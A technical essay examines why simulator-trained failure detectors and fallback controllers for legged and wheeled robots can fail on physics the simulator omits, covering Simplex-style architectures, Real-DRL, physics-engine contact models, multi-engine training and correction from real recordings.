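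The experimental results were more favourable than the theory. In ten trials on a real Unitree Go1 and five on a real toy-sized race car, SPiDR kept the safety cost within its limit. Plain domain randomization exceeded the limit on both robots, although it had stayed within it in simulation. In a simulated version of the race car, the training simulator left out some effects that the test simulator included, and SPiDR was the only one of four methods that stayed within the limit. This is probably because fast, sharp manoeuvres are sensitive to both known parameters and omitted effects, so a policy that avoids the first kind of uncertainty avoids some of the second. As and colleagues report that the race car's policies were slower and more conservative. This supports using a shared simulator, but the argument doesn't cover omitted effects that matter during gentle motion, where the simulators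 all agree.

### When a simulator-built detector is not blind

A detector built from the same simulator as the policy can still catch physics the simulator left out, without a second simulator. Its comparison must include a real measurement, the missing physics must affect one of its sensors, and its threshold must be low enough for that effect to cross.

To notice physics the simulator left out, a detector has to compare predictions with measurements that the simulator's error has not already distorted. ACoFi uses real images but passes them through a value function that learned the wrong physics. Cao and Bansal's filter makes a more direct comparison, but its encoder learned from the same recordings as the world model and takes the model's prediction as input together with the image, so an effect that the encoder ignores will not show up in the error. A robot that can compare joint angles,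 motor torques or accelerations with their predicted values avoids this weakness, because those comparisons are in physical units and need no encoder.

Whether a sensor picks up the effect depends on the hardware. When a foot sinks three centimetres into foam, the joint readings may be much the same as on a hard floor, because the body sinks with the leg. An accelerometer on the body should register the softer landing, and motor torques should show it too, since the ground pushes back later than predicted. Timing also matters, because prediction error appears only after the physics has acted. The ANYmal in Singh's recordings took a stride every 0.54 seconds, and in a trot the feet land in diagonal pairs, so it set feet down about every 0.27 seconds. If a robot loses its balance within two footfalls, its detector has one or two chances to respond.

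The threshold is the easiest condition to overlook. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector uses the accelerometer to measure how far the body sinks after each footfall and compares this with the simulator's prediction. On the plain simulated floor, the two differ by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.4 centimetres. A threshold that passes 99% of normal footfalls is then about 1 centimetre, and foam that adds 3 centimetres of sinking triggers it at once. Randomizing the ground height, payload and motor stiffness makes the policy more tolerant, but the detector's model doesn't know these values in advance, so the standard deviation grows to 1.6 centimetres. The threshold that passes 99% of normal footfalls rises to about 4 centimetres, and most footfalls on the foam pass as normal.

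A detector's performance can depend heavily on its threshold. On Seo and colleagues' car, the filter recognised 95% of unsafe states with the calibrated threshold and 43% after they raised it by 0.3.

The team can set the threshold from recordings of the real robot on ordinary floors, which contain only the variation that actually occurs. It can also give the prediction model a short history, so that the model works out the payload and motor stiffness and the remaining errors are small. A third option is to average the error over several footfalls, because random bumps push it up on one footfall and down on the next, while foam pushes it the same way every time. Over ten footfalls, the average of the random errors has a standard deviation of only about 0.5 centimetres, so a steady 3-centimetre error stands out clearly. Ten footfalls take 2.7 seconds at the ANYmal's pace, which is soon enough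 for a robot that is slowly wearing itself out on a soft floor but too late for one that is already falling. A careful design would therefore run a fast check with a high threshold alongside a slow one with a low threshold.

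## Whether the fallback still works when the simulator is wrong

Suppose the detector notices the foam in time. The outcome then depends on the fallback, and the team probably has a figure for it, such as recovery in 90% of simulated trials. That figure is an average over the postures, shoves and floors the simulator produced. But on the real robot, the fallback runs only after an alarm. The policy seldom gets into trouble in conditions it trained on, so a large share of the alarms that matter will come from conditions the simulator got wrong.

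### The selection effect

Let $x$ be the conditions of a run, $s(x)$ the chance that the fallback prevents harm in them, and $c(x)$ the chance that the policy fails in them and a timely alarm follows. A simulated test measures the plain average of $s$ over simulated conditions. In use, the success rate is a weighted average:

$$\text{success in use} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\,c(x)\,s(x)\,]}{\mathbb{E}[\,c(x)\,]}$$

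The weights $c(x)$ are largest where the policy is worst. If the fallback was trained in the same simulator, $s(x)$ tends to be lowest there too.

The fallback can succeed much less often in reality than in simulation, as the invented example from the estimate of harm per run shows. In 100,000 runs the policy fails 1,000 times, 900 of them because of physics missing from the simulator. The simulator-built detector gives a timely alarm in 180 of those 900 failures and in 95 of the 100 ordinary ones. After a timely alarm, the fallback saves 30% of the missing-physics runs and 90% of the ordinary ones, or about 140 of 275 (51%). The simulator contains only ordinary failures, so testing there would have given 90%.

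The independent detector gives a timely alarm in 720 of the 900 failures. The fallback is unchanged, but its success rate falls to 37% because most of the added alarms come from foam and similar cases. The number of saves still rises from about 140 to about 300. A team that upgrades its detector should therefore expect the fallback's success rate to drop.

False alarms distort the record in the opposite direction. Suppose the detector also raises an alarm in 1% of the runs that the policy would have completed, and the fallback handles 99% of those successfully. The log then contains about 1,120 successes in 1,265 activations, or 89%, which hides the fallback's 51% success rate when it was needed. A fallback's field record therefore means little until somebody separates the needless activations from the needed ones. This is hard on a real robot because nobody can observe what the policy would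 have done.

The fallback starts in whatever posture the failing policy left the robot, so the selection affects posture as well as the floor. A wrong safety value delays the switch to the fallback, which makes that posture worse.

Some published guarantees depend on this selection not occurring. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) study safety filters that replace a planner's risky action with one from a backup policy. They call a state *recoverable* if the backup policy, started there, avoids failure for a fixed number of steps and ends in a set of states that it never leaves. They set the filter's threshold using recorded hazards, meaning actions after which the backup could not recover. With at least 19 such hazards, they can limit the chance of accepting a new one to 5%. The bound requires the recorded hazards and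 those met in use to be *exchangeable*, which roughly means that they look like draws from one distribution. Hazards from a rigid simulated floor and hazards from foam do not meet this requirement. The proof also assumes that the robot starts in a recoverable state, and teams normally identify those states by running the backup in simulation.

### A recovery policy from the same simulator

A learned recovery policy is the fallback most exposed to the selection effect, because good recoveries are fast and depend on precise contact. A standard simplified model treats the robot as a mass on a weightless leg. If the mass is directly above the supporting foot and moves sideways at speed $v$, the robot can stop itself by stepping to a point

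$$d = v\sqrt{h/g}$$

away from the old foothold, where $h$ is the height of the mass and $g$ is gravity. A four-legged robot with its body at 0.3 metres and a sideways speed of 0.5 metres per second must step about 9 centimetres. While it waits for the new foot to take the load, the required distance grows exponentially. If foam delays the load by a twentieth of a second, the distance is nearly 12 centimetres, a third more than on a hard floor. A policy that learned its step length on rigid ground will put the foot in the wrong place.

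A robot that takes one wrong step may still avoid a fall by taking another, and a policy that receives a history of sensor readings can react when the first step goes badly. Choosing a learned recovery therefore means assuming that the tolerance the policy gained from training with random shoves and varied friction extends to effects that were absent from its training. Agile But Safe showed on a real robot that it sometimes does, but the success rate in the simulator is weak evidence of how often.

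### Simplex: a simple controller with a safe region

Control engineers have an older answer, the *Simplex architecture*. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, published its principle in 2001 under the motto "using simplicity to control complexity". *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. A team has a fast sorting program that it cannot verify and a slow one that it has proved correct. It lets the fast program rearrange the list but not alter any item, checks that the output is in order, and sets a timer. If the fast program finishes late or gets the order wrong, the slow one sorts the list instead. The result is always correct, whatever is wrong with the fast program.

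A robot's motor command has no such check, because nobody can say whether one command is "correct". Sha instead lets the complex controller issue any command that leaves the system in a state from which the simple controller could still keep it stable. A Simplex system therefore has three parts: a complex controller without guarantees, a simple trusted one, and a switching rule that compares the state with a *safe region*.

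Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, write the rule out for a delivery robot on a two-metre-wide pavement. A learned controller $C_p$ drives, and a conventional path-following controller $C_a$ stands by. The rule is

$$D(x) = \begin{cases} C_p(x) & \text{if } x' \in X_S \text{ and } t \ge t_a + T_d \\ C_a(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

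Here $x'$ is the state that a model predicts one step ahead under the learned controller's command. The region $X_S$ contains the states from which $C_a$ can return the robot to its path without straying more than a metre from it. The last switch to $C_a$ happened at time $t_a$. The robot must then stay under the fallback for at least the *dwell time* $T_d$, because rapid switching between two stable controllers can make a robot unstable.

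In this rule, the prediction $x'$, the region $X_S$ and the design of $C_a$ all depend on the model of the robot. Jäger and colleagues describe the robot by its position, its heading, and the speed and turning rate that the controller commands. Such a model can't represent a wheel spinning on wet leaves. Jäger and colleagues warn that the switching module can rely on the fallback only while the assumptions behind its guarantee hold, and that a designer has to list those assumptions explicitly. They also computed $X_S$ by simulating the fallback from many starting positions, so a conventional controller can still depend on a simulator.

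A warehouse robot with wheels shows how a Simplex system fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it drives at 2 metres per second and that its designer measured a braking deceleration of 4 metres per second squared. It needs

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{2^2}{2 \times 4} = 0.5 \text{ metres}$$

to stop, so the safe region ends half a metre from the shelf. On a patch of spilled oil the real deceleration is 2, and the robot needs a metre. The switching rule works as designed, the trusted controller brakes as hard as it can, and the robot hits the shelf at 1.4 metres per second. No component malfunctioned. The region was correct for a different floor.

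Simplex was designed to protect against faulty software, and it has long been used for that. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) cites its use in automated landing manoeuvres of an F-16 fighter, with a safe region that engineers calculated from matrix inequalities. Sha points to the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a second controller based on control laws from the 747, with more than 25 years of service. The normal controller is supposed to keep the 777 within the flight conditions that the older laws can handle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* notes that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller, so it fails if an operating system crash stops the trusted controller or the switching module.

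Newer versions of the Simplex architecture often prevent a frozen or hacked neural network from stopping the safe controller. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) run the network under one operating system and the monitor and safe controller under another, isolated on the same chip. This separation doesn't help if both halves contain the same wrong model of the floor. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that duplicated computing is still vulnerable to correlated and design-level faults, which are common in learned components, and recommends using different algorithms or kinds of sensor instead.

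### Letting the model be wrong by a known amount

In *L1Simplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2013) observed that Simplex stops working when physical damage changes the way the system moves. They made the trusted controller adaptive, so that it estimates the error in its own model while running and compensates for it. According to *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021), this version handled model errors that grow in proportion to the state, and its successor, RSimplex, extended the method to nonlinear errors.

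Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018), in *RSimplex*, write the system as

$$\dot x = Ax + Bu + \sigma$$

where $x$ is the state, $u$ the command, and $A$ and $B$ are the known model. Everything the model gets wrong goes into $\sigma$, such as the extra friction from a damaged wheel. Since $x$ and $u$ are available, $\sigma$ is in principle just $\dot x - Ax - Bu$. Differentiating noisy sensor readings would give a useless estimate, so they built a monitor whose output equals a smoothed version of $\sigma$. They proved that the equality holds whatever commands the complex controller sends.

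The design then uses this estimate as follows:

1. The system switches to the trusted controller if the estimated error passes a threshold, even if the state looks safe.
2. It also switches if the state is about to leave the safe region, as in the original Simplex.
3. The trusted controller uses the estimate, or an adaptive law of its own, to cancel the error.
4. Under that controller the real state follows an ideal model to within a fixed distance. The engineers can therefore compute the safe region from the ideal model and allow for that distance.

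This design combines a prediction-error detector with a fallback that can counter the error that set off the alarm. When the simulator leaves out some physics, that is an improvement on the warehouse robot's brake.

The guarantee from Wang and colleagues still requires known limits on how large $\sigma$ can be and how quickly it varies with the state. It also requires that changes in the physics not follow each other too fast and that the sensors and actuators not fail. A team therefore no longer has to identify the missing effect, but it must know how large the effect can get, which is hard to establish for something nobody has thought of. A generous limit is safe but shrinks the region in which the complex controller may operate. Feet hitting the ground also make the conditions harder to meet, because contact forces appear almost instantly, several times a second.

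The monitor also can't estimate an error until it affects the robot's motion. When the warehouse robot drives gently over the oil patch, its wheels hardly slip, so the estimated error stays near zero and the safe region is still too large when the robot has to brake. The error from foam is easier to estimate because foam disturbs every footfall.

### Real-DRL: a fallback recomputed on the robot

*Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) applies these ideas to a walking robot with a learned policy. It begins by criticizing earlier designs that pair a learned controller with a physics-based backup. Those designs assume the backup is safe, which becomes doubtful when the backup's model differs greatly from reality, as it can in freezing rain or on wild terrain. The earlier backups also used one fixed model, computed in advance.

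Real-DRL grew out of an earlier design by much the same group, described in *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2024). In that design, a policy pre-trained in a simulator kept learning on the real robot while a physics-based controller corrected it. Real-DRL can start learning from scratch. It has three parts: a learned policy (the "student"), a physics-based fallback (the "teacher") and a trigger.

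The trigger uses two nested sets of limits. On the real robot, a Unitree A1 quadruped, the outer limits were a forward speed within 0.6 metres per second of the commanded speed and a body height within 12 centimetres of the target. The inner limits are the outer ones multiplied by $\eta$. With $\eta = 0.6$, the teacher takes over once the speed is off by 0.36 metres per second or the height by 7.2 centimetres. The gap between the two sets leaves time for computing and for the motors to respond. The trigger detects unfamiliar physics only through its effect on speed and height.

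When the trigger fires at time $k$, the teacher goes through these steps:

1. It reads the state $s(k)$ and computes a linear model, the matrices $A(s(k))$ and $B(s(k))$, for the robot's present posture.
2. It sets a goal $s^*$ at a fixed fraction $\chi$ of the present error. With $\chi = 0.3$, a body that is 7.2 centimetres too low gets a target about 2 centimetres too low.
3. It solves a set of matrix inequalities for a gain $F_k$, which turns the distance from the goal into a command, $a = F_k(s - s^*)$.
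4. It applies these commands until the state is back inside the inner limits, and the student takes over again. The student also learns from the recorded rescue.

The errors $e = s - s^*$ then follow

$$e(t+1) = A(s(k))\,e(t) + B(s(k))\,a(t) + h(e(t))$$

where $h$ collects everything the model omits. Mao and colleagues prove that the state stays within the outer limits and returns inside the inner ones, provided that $h$ stays below a bound $\kappa$. If the measured error exceeds the bound, the teacher compares the state it predicted with the one the sensors report and adds a command meant to cancel the difference.

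Recomputing the matrices accounts for the robot's tilt, but not for a soft floor or a heavier load, because the matrices describe the robot as one rigid body and their only live inputs are the body's angles. The effects of the floor and load go into $h$, so the protection against missing physics comes from the bound and the extra command, much as in RSimplex.

The trial settings, as printed, also violate the theorem's conditions, so the theorem does not cover the trials. One condition, $(1-\chi)\,\eta < \theta$, ensures that the rescue begins inside the small region where the guarantee applies. The settings listed for the real robot are $\chi = 0.3$, $\eta = 0.6$ and $\theta = 0.3$, so the left side is 0.42 and the condition fails. It also fails for the simulated trials. Another passage gives $\eta = 0.3$ for the real robot, which satisfies this condition but violates another one, on the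 size of $\kappa$. A misprint may explain the discrepancy.

### What the quadruped trials showed

In the indoor trials, Mao and colleagues compared Real-DRL with a policy from an earlier method, Phy-DRL, which they had trained in a simulator with randomized friction and delays. They tested that policy both unchanged and with continued learning on the robot. They report that the simulator-trained policy could not keep the real robot within its limits, while Real-DRL kept it within them throughout. To see what the student had learned, they switched the teacher off in the first and twentieth episodes. After 20 episodes of 15 seconds each, five minutes in all, the student could walk safely by itself.

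They then subjected the robot to disturbances it had not encountered during learning: random errors added to its commands, payloads of about 4 pounds dropped on its back, kicks, a side push, and a computing fault that interrupted the controller. Real-DRL kept the robot safe under three combinations of these disturbances.

The results are encouraging but limited. They are reported as plots and videos, without counts of trials or falls. The simulator-trained policy was trained at a commanded speed of 0.6 metres per second but tested at 0.35, so the test changed the task as well as the physics. Its training randomized only friction and delay, so it was also far from the strongest policy a simulator can produce. The disturbances did not include a soft floor.

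A second experiment used a simulated Unitree Go2 in Isaac Gym, on uneven ground with movable stones, obstacles and unexpected patches of ice. All the learned controllers trained there for 4,500 episodes before the comparison.

| Controller | Outcome | Waypoints reached (of 4) | Travel time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLF-DRL (learned, no fallback) | Fell | 0 | – | – |
| Phy-DRL (learned, no fallback) | Collided | 1 | – | – |
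| Runtime assurance (fixed-model fallback) | Fell | 2 | – | – |
| Neural Simplex (fixed-model fallback) | Collided | 2 | – | – |
| Teacher alone | Success | 4 | 55.5 s | 26,800 J |
| Real-DRL | Success | 4 | 45.3 s | 21,700 J |

Both systems with a fixed-model fallback failed, as the criticism of earlier designs predicts. The teacher finished the course alone, and the learned student mainly made the robot faster and more efficient. However, the table reports only one outcome per controller. The test also ran in a simulator that the policies had trained in, and low friction on ice is a parameter that simulators already have. In a separate video comparison on stony ground, a teacher with a fixed model failed to keep the robot safe, while one with the recomputed model kept it safe and also withstood kicks.

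Anyone considering this kind of fallback should check what it still takes for granted:

- The robot must measure its height, speed and tilt correctly. Many legged robots work out their speed from the movement of the legs, on the assumption that a standing foot stays still. On foam the foot is sinking, so the speed estimate is off by the speed of the sinking.
- The model treats the robot as one rigid body with ten state variables, which leaves out the legs' own mass and movement.
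- The teacher commands six accelerations of the body, three straight and three turning, and the feet must produce them by pushing on the ground. If ice or foam limits the push, the calculation is right and the robot still doesn't get the force.
- The error $h$ must stay below its bound, or the extra command must cancel it. That command treats the error as nearly the same from one reading to the next, a thirtieth of a second apart, which is doubtful at the moment a foot lands.
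- The computer must keep up. Solving the inequalities took 14 milliseconds on a desktop, 36 on an NVIDIA Jetson, a computer small enough for a robot to carry, and 150 on a Raspberry Pi. The robot's control period was 33 milliseconds.

### Stops, crouches, brakes and power cuts

Nesti and colleagues observe that the safe controller in a Simplex system typically just halts the machine. Halting needs far less knowledge than walking, but whether it is safe depends on the machine. They tested their architecture on a wheeled rover and on a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motor must keep upright. The rover is usually safe when stopped, but the pendulum falls over, and a humanoid halted in mid-stride is more like the pendulum.

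For a walking robot, a *controlled stop* means finishing the step and standing still. The robot must balance to do this, so stopping relies on nearly as much physics as walking does. On foam, a slow stop with all four feet down will probably succeed, but a stop from a run requires the same braking steps that the policy failed at.

A *crouch* relies on much less physics, so it was the most promising fallback for the inspection robot on the foam, provided the robot was not already moving fast. Lowering the body to half its normal height also halves the energy it can lose in a fall. The motors must still respond and the ground must hold the robot, so stairs and ledges are a problem. Crouching can also harm anything fragile or living underneath.

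In a *planned fall*, the robot gives up on staying upright. It bends its joints, turns its stronger parts towards the floor and accepts the impact. This suits a humanoid that can no longer recover its balance. If the team trains the falling motion in the simulator, however, the impact forces come from the simulator's contact model. The real impact will be gentler than predicted if the floor is softer than the simulated one, but harder if the robot lands on something stiffer, such as a steel step.

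A wheeled robot's brake has no learned component, so a simulator error can't stop it from clamping, but it can make the robot brake at the wrong time. The warehouse robot had a working brake and still hit the shelf because somebody had calculated the braking distance for a dry floor. Braking earlier or driving more slowly solves this without a better model. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter, which more than makes up for a floor with half the grip.

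A *power cut* depends less on physics than any other fallback, but it makes a balancing robot fall. If a humanoid's joints lock when its centre of mass is 0.8 metres above its feet, a lean of 2 degrees grows to 30 degrees in about a second. This is because the lean multiplies by roughly 2.7 every 0.29 seconds once the fall is under way. If the joints go limp instead, the robot folds up sooner and less predictably. A four-legged robot that is standing still drops by the length of its legs when the power is cut.

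A fallback's $r$ depends on how the team defines harm. If any fall counts as harm, cutting power to a humanoid has $r = 1$, since it never prevents a fall. If harm means injuring a person and nobody is within reach, the same power cut may have an $r$ close to zero. A team should therefore define harm before it compares a clever fallback with a crude one.

### The case for a heavily randomized recovery policy

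One argument for a learned recovery policy is that simple controllers are wrong about physics too. Every safe region comes from some model, often with the same mass and motor figures as the simulator. Simple controllers also work only in a limited range of postures. In the pendulum example that Wang and colleagues use, the linear model is good for leans of up to 0.3 radians, about 17 degrees. A robot that has stumbled may be leaning much further than that when the alarm goes off, while a learned policy can be trained to recover from far worse positions.

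Training with random pushes and torques should also give some protection against effects nobody simulated, as it did in Agile But Safe, because any missing effect acts on the robot as an unexpected force or torque. But unlike a random push, the error on foam depends on what the robot does. The harder the leg pushes, the deeper the foot sinks and the later the force arrives. A policy that follows a weak leg push with a stronger one, which works on hard ground, may dig the foot in deeper.

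The best head-to-head evidence for learned fallbacks is the forest walk by Lee and colleagues, in which a simulator-trained policy outperformed an older controller, but at ordinary walking rather than recovering from a stumble. The comparison by Mao and colleagues favours physics-based fallbacks, but the learned policy it tested was the weakly randomized one described above. A designer would want to see a strong learned recovery policy and a simple controller start from the same stumbles on a surface that no simulator included, and neither experiment does this.

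A robot can also use both, trying the learned recovery first and crouching if the lean is still growing after the first step, but the crouch then starts from a worse posture. In the invented example, the learned recovery saves 90% of ordinary stumbles and 30% of those from missing physics. Suppose an immediate crouch saves 80% of either kind and a late crouch only 50%. Recovery followed by a late crouch then saves 95% of ordinary stumbles and 65% of the others. That beats the immediate crouch only if missing physics causes fewer than half of the alarms that follow real policy failures. In the example it causes 65% of those alarms with the simulator-built detector and 88% with the independent one, so the robot should crouch immediately. The learned recovery should come first on a robot whose stumbles mostly come from shoves and kicks.

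## Choosing an independent source of knowledge about the robot

Almost every remedy for a blind detector or a fragile fallback needs a fact that the first simulator did not supply, such as how much real footfalls vary or how far the real robot travels before it stops. A team can look for such facts in a second physics engine, recordings of the robot, the laws of mechanics, an extra sensor, a mechanism or a person's judgement. Each source replaces some rows of the trace and leaves others shared, and a team can't reliably tell which rows it replaces from how different it looks from the first simulator.

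### How physics engines differ

A *physics engine* is the part of a simulator that computes motion and contact. Away from contact, engines have little to disagree about. They solve the standard equation of motion for linked rigid bodies,

$$M(q)\,\dot v + b(q,v) = \tau$$

where $q$ is the robot's position and posture, $v$ its velocities, $M$ a matrix built from its masses, $b$ the effect of gravity and rotation, and $\tau$ the motor torques. Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021), in *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, compared the engines Drake, MuJoCo and Bullet with real collisions and took their contact-free motion to be identical.

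Contact is harder, because a correct solution has to satisfy three rules at once. A floor can push on a foot but not pull, and only while the two touch. Friction cannot exceed a fixed multiple $\mu$ of the pressing force. And when a foot slides, friction acts so as to remove as much energy as it can. Solving all three exactly is slow, so the common engines give something up. Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Models in Robotics*, rebuilt the solvers in one framework and slid a simulated cube across a plane with each:

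- The method that Bullet, PhysX, ODE and DART use by default replaces the circular friction limit with a pyramid. Friction then leans towards the pyramid's corners, and the cube drifts off a straight line.
- MuJoCo, and one of Drake's solvers, let a sliding object feel the floor slightly before touching it. The gap is $\Delta t\,\mu\,v$, so a foot sliding at 0.5 metres per second with $\mu = 0.6$ and a time step of 5 milliseconds glides 1.5 millimetres above the ground. The cube bounced a little as it slid.
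- RaiSim enforces the no-force-at-a-distance rule but not the energy rule, and its cube lost less energy than it should have.

A policy that relies on one of these quirks will probably do worse in an engine without it, and a second engine is mainly useful for exposing that reliance. Some solvers also produce contact forces that stretch or squeeze an object without changing its motion. Le Lidec and colleagues warn that these forces may not match what a force sensor reads. A detector that compares simulated foot forces with measured ones could therefore raise alarms on an ordinary floor.

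None of these differences concerns foam. A second engine helps there only if it has a setting for softness that the first one lacks. The Drake model that Acosta and colleagues tested computes the pressing force as

$$f_n = k\,(1 + b\,\dot\delta)\,\delta$$

where $\delta$ is how far the two bodies overlap, $\dot\delta$ is how fast the overlap grows, $k$ is a stiffness and $b$ controls energy loss. A 15-kilogram robot trotting on two legs at a time puts about 74 newtons on each foot, so a floor that gives 3 centimetres has a $k$ of about 2,500 newtons per metre. That is within the range Acosta and colleagues searched when they fitted this model to a two-legged robot. This engine can therefore imitate foam, apart from its late spring-back, but only if somebody thinks of setting $k$ that low. Acosta and colleagues noted in 2021 that developers rarely randomized any contact parameter except friction.

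### What two engines still share

Simulators with different names may run on the same physics engine. Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim both run on PhysX, while MJX and MJWarp run on MuJoCo's physics (*ComFree-Sim*, 2026). Components from different laboratories may also come from the same simulator. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, surveyed 113 learning methods for robot hands and found that almost half of them train in simulation, nearly all of those in the same simulator. Le Lidec and colleagues list the collision-detection library libccd under MuJoCo, Drake, Bullet and ODE, so even engines with different contact solvers may share the code that detects whether a foot is touching anything.

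The robot description file is the larger problem. Acosta and colleagues replayed 22 landings of Cassie, a two-legged robot, in Drake and MuJoCo, using the motor torques measured on the real machine. Both engines reproduced the main motion well. Differences between Cassie and its description, perhaps in the spring constants and joint damping, limited their accuracy. When Cassie landed on the backs of its feet, both simulated robots twisted more than the real one, probably because both engines represent a foot as a few points, which cannot resist twisting as a real patch of rubber can. A separate test with 550 tosses of an acrylic cube included some throws that none of the three engines compared could reproduce accurately.

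Copying a parameter from one engine to another can also introduce an error. A tilt test measured the cube's friction coefficient as 0.18, but the values that best fit the real tosses were 0.10 in Drake, 0.22 in MuJoCo and 0.36 in Bullet. The coefficient seems to compensate for some of each engine's other errors, so the same friction range represents different real surfaces in two engines.

These results are also the best reason to trust a single good engine. After tuning, the average error in the cube's position was 13.5% of its width in Drake, 14.9% in Bullet and 25.1% in MuJoCo, and a wide range of stiffness and damping values worked about equally well. If the robot's floors are hard and its impacts ordinary, checking against a second engine may reveal very little.

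### Training in several engines at once

Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *PolySim*, trained one policy in several engines in parallel. Their simulated Unitree G1 humanoid had to copy 14 recorded human movements, and an attempt failed if the average position error of its body parts ever exceeded half a metre. The success rates show how badly policies travel from one engine to the next:

| Trained in | Tested in Isaac Gym | Isaac Sim | Genesis | MuJoCo |
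|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym | 100% | 32% | 23% | 50% |
| Isaac Sim | 14% | 96% | 60% | 4% |
| Genesis | 4% | 72% | 100% | 12% |
| Isaac Sim and Genesis | 40% | 100% | 100% | 10% |

Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim run on the same underlying physics, yet policies moved between them fail most of the time, so settings and software versions evidently matter a good deal. Disagreement between two simulators therefore does not prove that they are independent, because both may still model the same floor incorrectly.

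Training in all three engines raised success in MuJoCo, which was not used for training, to about 56%. The headline gain of 52.8% is in percentage points and is measured against the worst single engine. The gain over the best one, Isaac Gym, is 6.4 points. These policies were trained without the usual randomization of parameters. Lei and colleagues did compare with randomized training on one movement. The single-engine policies had a 10% success rate in MuJoCo and the three-engine policy 100%, which is impressive but limited to that movement. Each training step took 5.0 seconds with three engines, against 2.1 with Isaac Gym alone. Lei and colleagues report that the policies worked on a real G1 without further tuning, but they give no trial counts and did not run a single-engine policy for comparison.

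They also offer a proof that a mixture of engines comes closer to reality than any single engine. The proof assumes that the real robot's behaviour is closer to some weighted blend of the engines than to any one of them, and it uses the best possible blend, which a team cannot identify without real data. If every engine has a rigid floor, every blend does too. Their software also uses one specification of friction, masses, motor gains and robot description for all the engines, so several rows of the trace stay shared by design.

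A team with three simulators can train the policy, detector and fallback in all three, or reserve one for the detector or the fallback. Training everything in all three makes each component more tolerant and lowers the policy's failure rate, but the components still share all three simulators. Reserving one reduces the overlap in failures but gives the policy less variety in training. PolySim is evidence only that training in several simulators lowers the policy's failure rate.

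### Recordings from the real robot

A recording from the real robot reflects every effect that acted on it that day, including effects nobody has identified. It has no data on events that didn't happen, and a robot that people look after rarely falls. Learning to walk entirely on hardware would take a two-legged robot months of continuous operation, according to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025). Correcting a model that came from a simulator takes far less time on hardware.

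Xiao, He and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Deep Policy Adaptation*, did this with a one-tenth-scale racing car that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. The method has four steps:

1. In a simulator, they train a network to predict the car's next state from its present state, the command and a summary of conditions such as drag. They train the driving policy there too.
2. Still in the simulator, they train an *adaptation module*, which estimates the summary of conditions from the car's recent states and commands, because a real car cannot read its own drag.
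3. They drive the real car in circles on clear ground and use the recording to correct the prediction network and the adaptation module. The recording was 0.1% of the size of the simulated data. That is about 20,000 samples, or some 17 minutes at the car's 20 steps per second.
4. On the real car, a safety filter changes the policy's command as little as possible, subject to

$$h(\hat x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(x_t) + \epsilon$$

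Here $h$ is a safety margin that must stay above zero, $\hat x_{t+1}$ is the predicted next state, $\eta$ limits how much of the margin the car may use up in one step, and $\epsilon$ is an allowance for prediction error. With a margin of 1 metre and $\eta = 0.1$, the predicted margin one step later must be at least 0.9 metres plus $\epsilon$.

The correction made predictions roughly ten times more accurate. It raised the share of safe runs from 34% to 75% for the car alone, from 70% to 90% when the car dragged a cardboard box, and from 45% to 100% when it dragged a chair. The box and the chair appeared in neither the simulator nor the recording. But the simulator did include random drag forces, so this shows that the system handled a familiar effect well at an unfamiliar strength. With the chair, the corrected system reached its goal in 80% of runs, down from 100%. Xiao and colleagues don't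 report how many runs these rates are based on. The guarantee assumes that the prediction error stays within a known bound, which they admit is hard to establish.

This car's filter takes its model of motion from the recording, not from the policy's simulator. The filter and the policy still share one input, the adaptation module's estimate. If the module misjudges a slippery patch, both act on the same mistake.

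Later work has mostly used real data to train the policy. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes a method that trains on real demonstrations and simulated data together. Average success across six tasks, on a robot arm and a humanoid, rose from 45% to 83%. Real-DRL goes further and lets its policy learn on the robot. Using real data this way is usually worthwhile because it lowers the policy's own failure rate. But a detector built from the same recordings as the policy is less independent of it, so a team that wants independent backups should reserve some recordings for them.

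Lei and colleagues object that tuning a simulator to real data still leaves the team with one engine's physics. That is true when the data only adjust the engine's existing parameters, but less true of Xiao and colleagues' method, where the data correct a neural network that can depart from the engine's equations wherever there are recordings.

A subtler weakness of recordings, which argmin notes, is that expensive robots always run with their controllers on, and data gathered this way cannot reveal the robot's true parameters. Take a robot with one state, $x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + b\,u_t$, running a controller $u_t = k\,x_t$ with $k = -0.5$. Suppose the true values are $a = 1.7$ and $b = 2$. The recording then shows the state shrinking to 0.7 of its previous value at every step, because $1.7 - 0.5 \times 2 = 0.7$. A model with $a = 1.2$ and $b = 1$ fits just as well, because $1.2 - 0.5 = 0.7$.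 Suppose the fallback then applies a stronger correction, $k = -2$. The fitted model multiplies the state by $-0.8$ at each step, so it predicts recovery. The real robot's state is multiplied by $-2.3$ at each step, so the robot goes out of control. Recordings made under the policy may therefore reveal little about how the robot responds to its fallback. The solution is to vary the commands in ways that don't depend on the state, as Xiao and colleagues did by driving in pre-programmed circles.

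### Laws and limits

Newton's laws hold on every floor and need no training data, so a check against them seems a good independent source. *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Or, 2026) compares scores for detecting altered recordings rather than testing a physical law, and it claims no guarantee of physical feasibility. The recordings show a small pusher moving on a plane and were cut into 3.2-second windows, 5,250 with either the positions or the commands altered and 700 untouched. The error of a learned one-step prediction separated the two groups best, at 0.982, where 0.5 is chance. A measure of how jumpy the positions were reached 0.592. Taking the largest of several scores gave 0.957, which is worse than prediction error alone.

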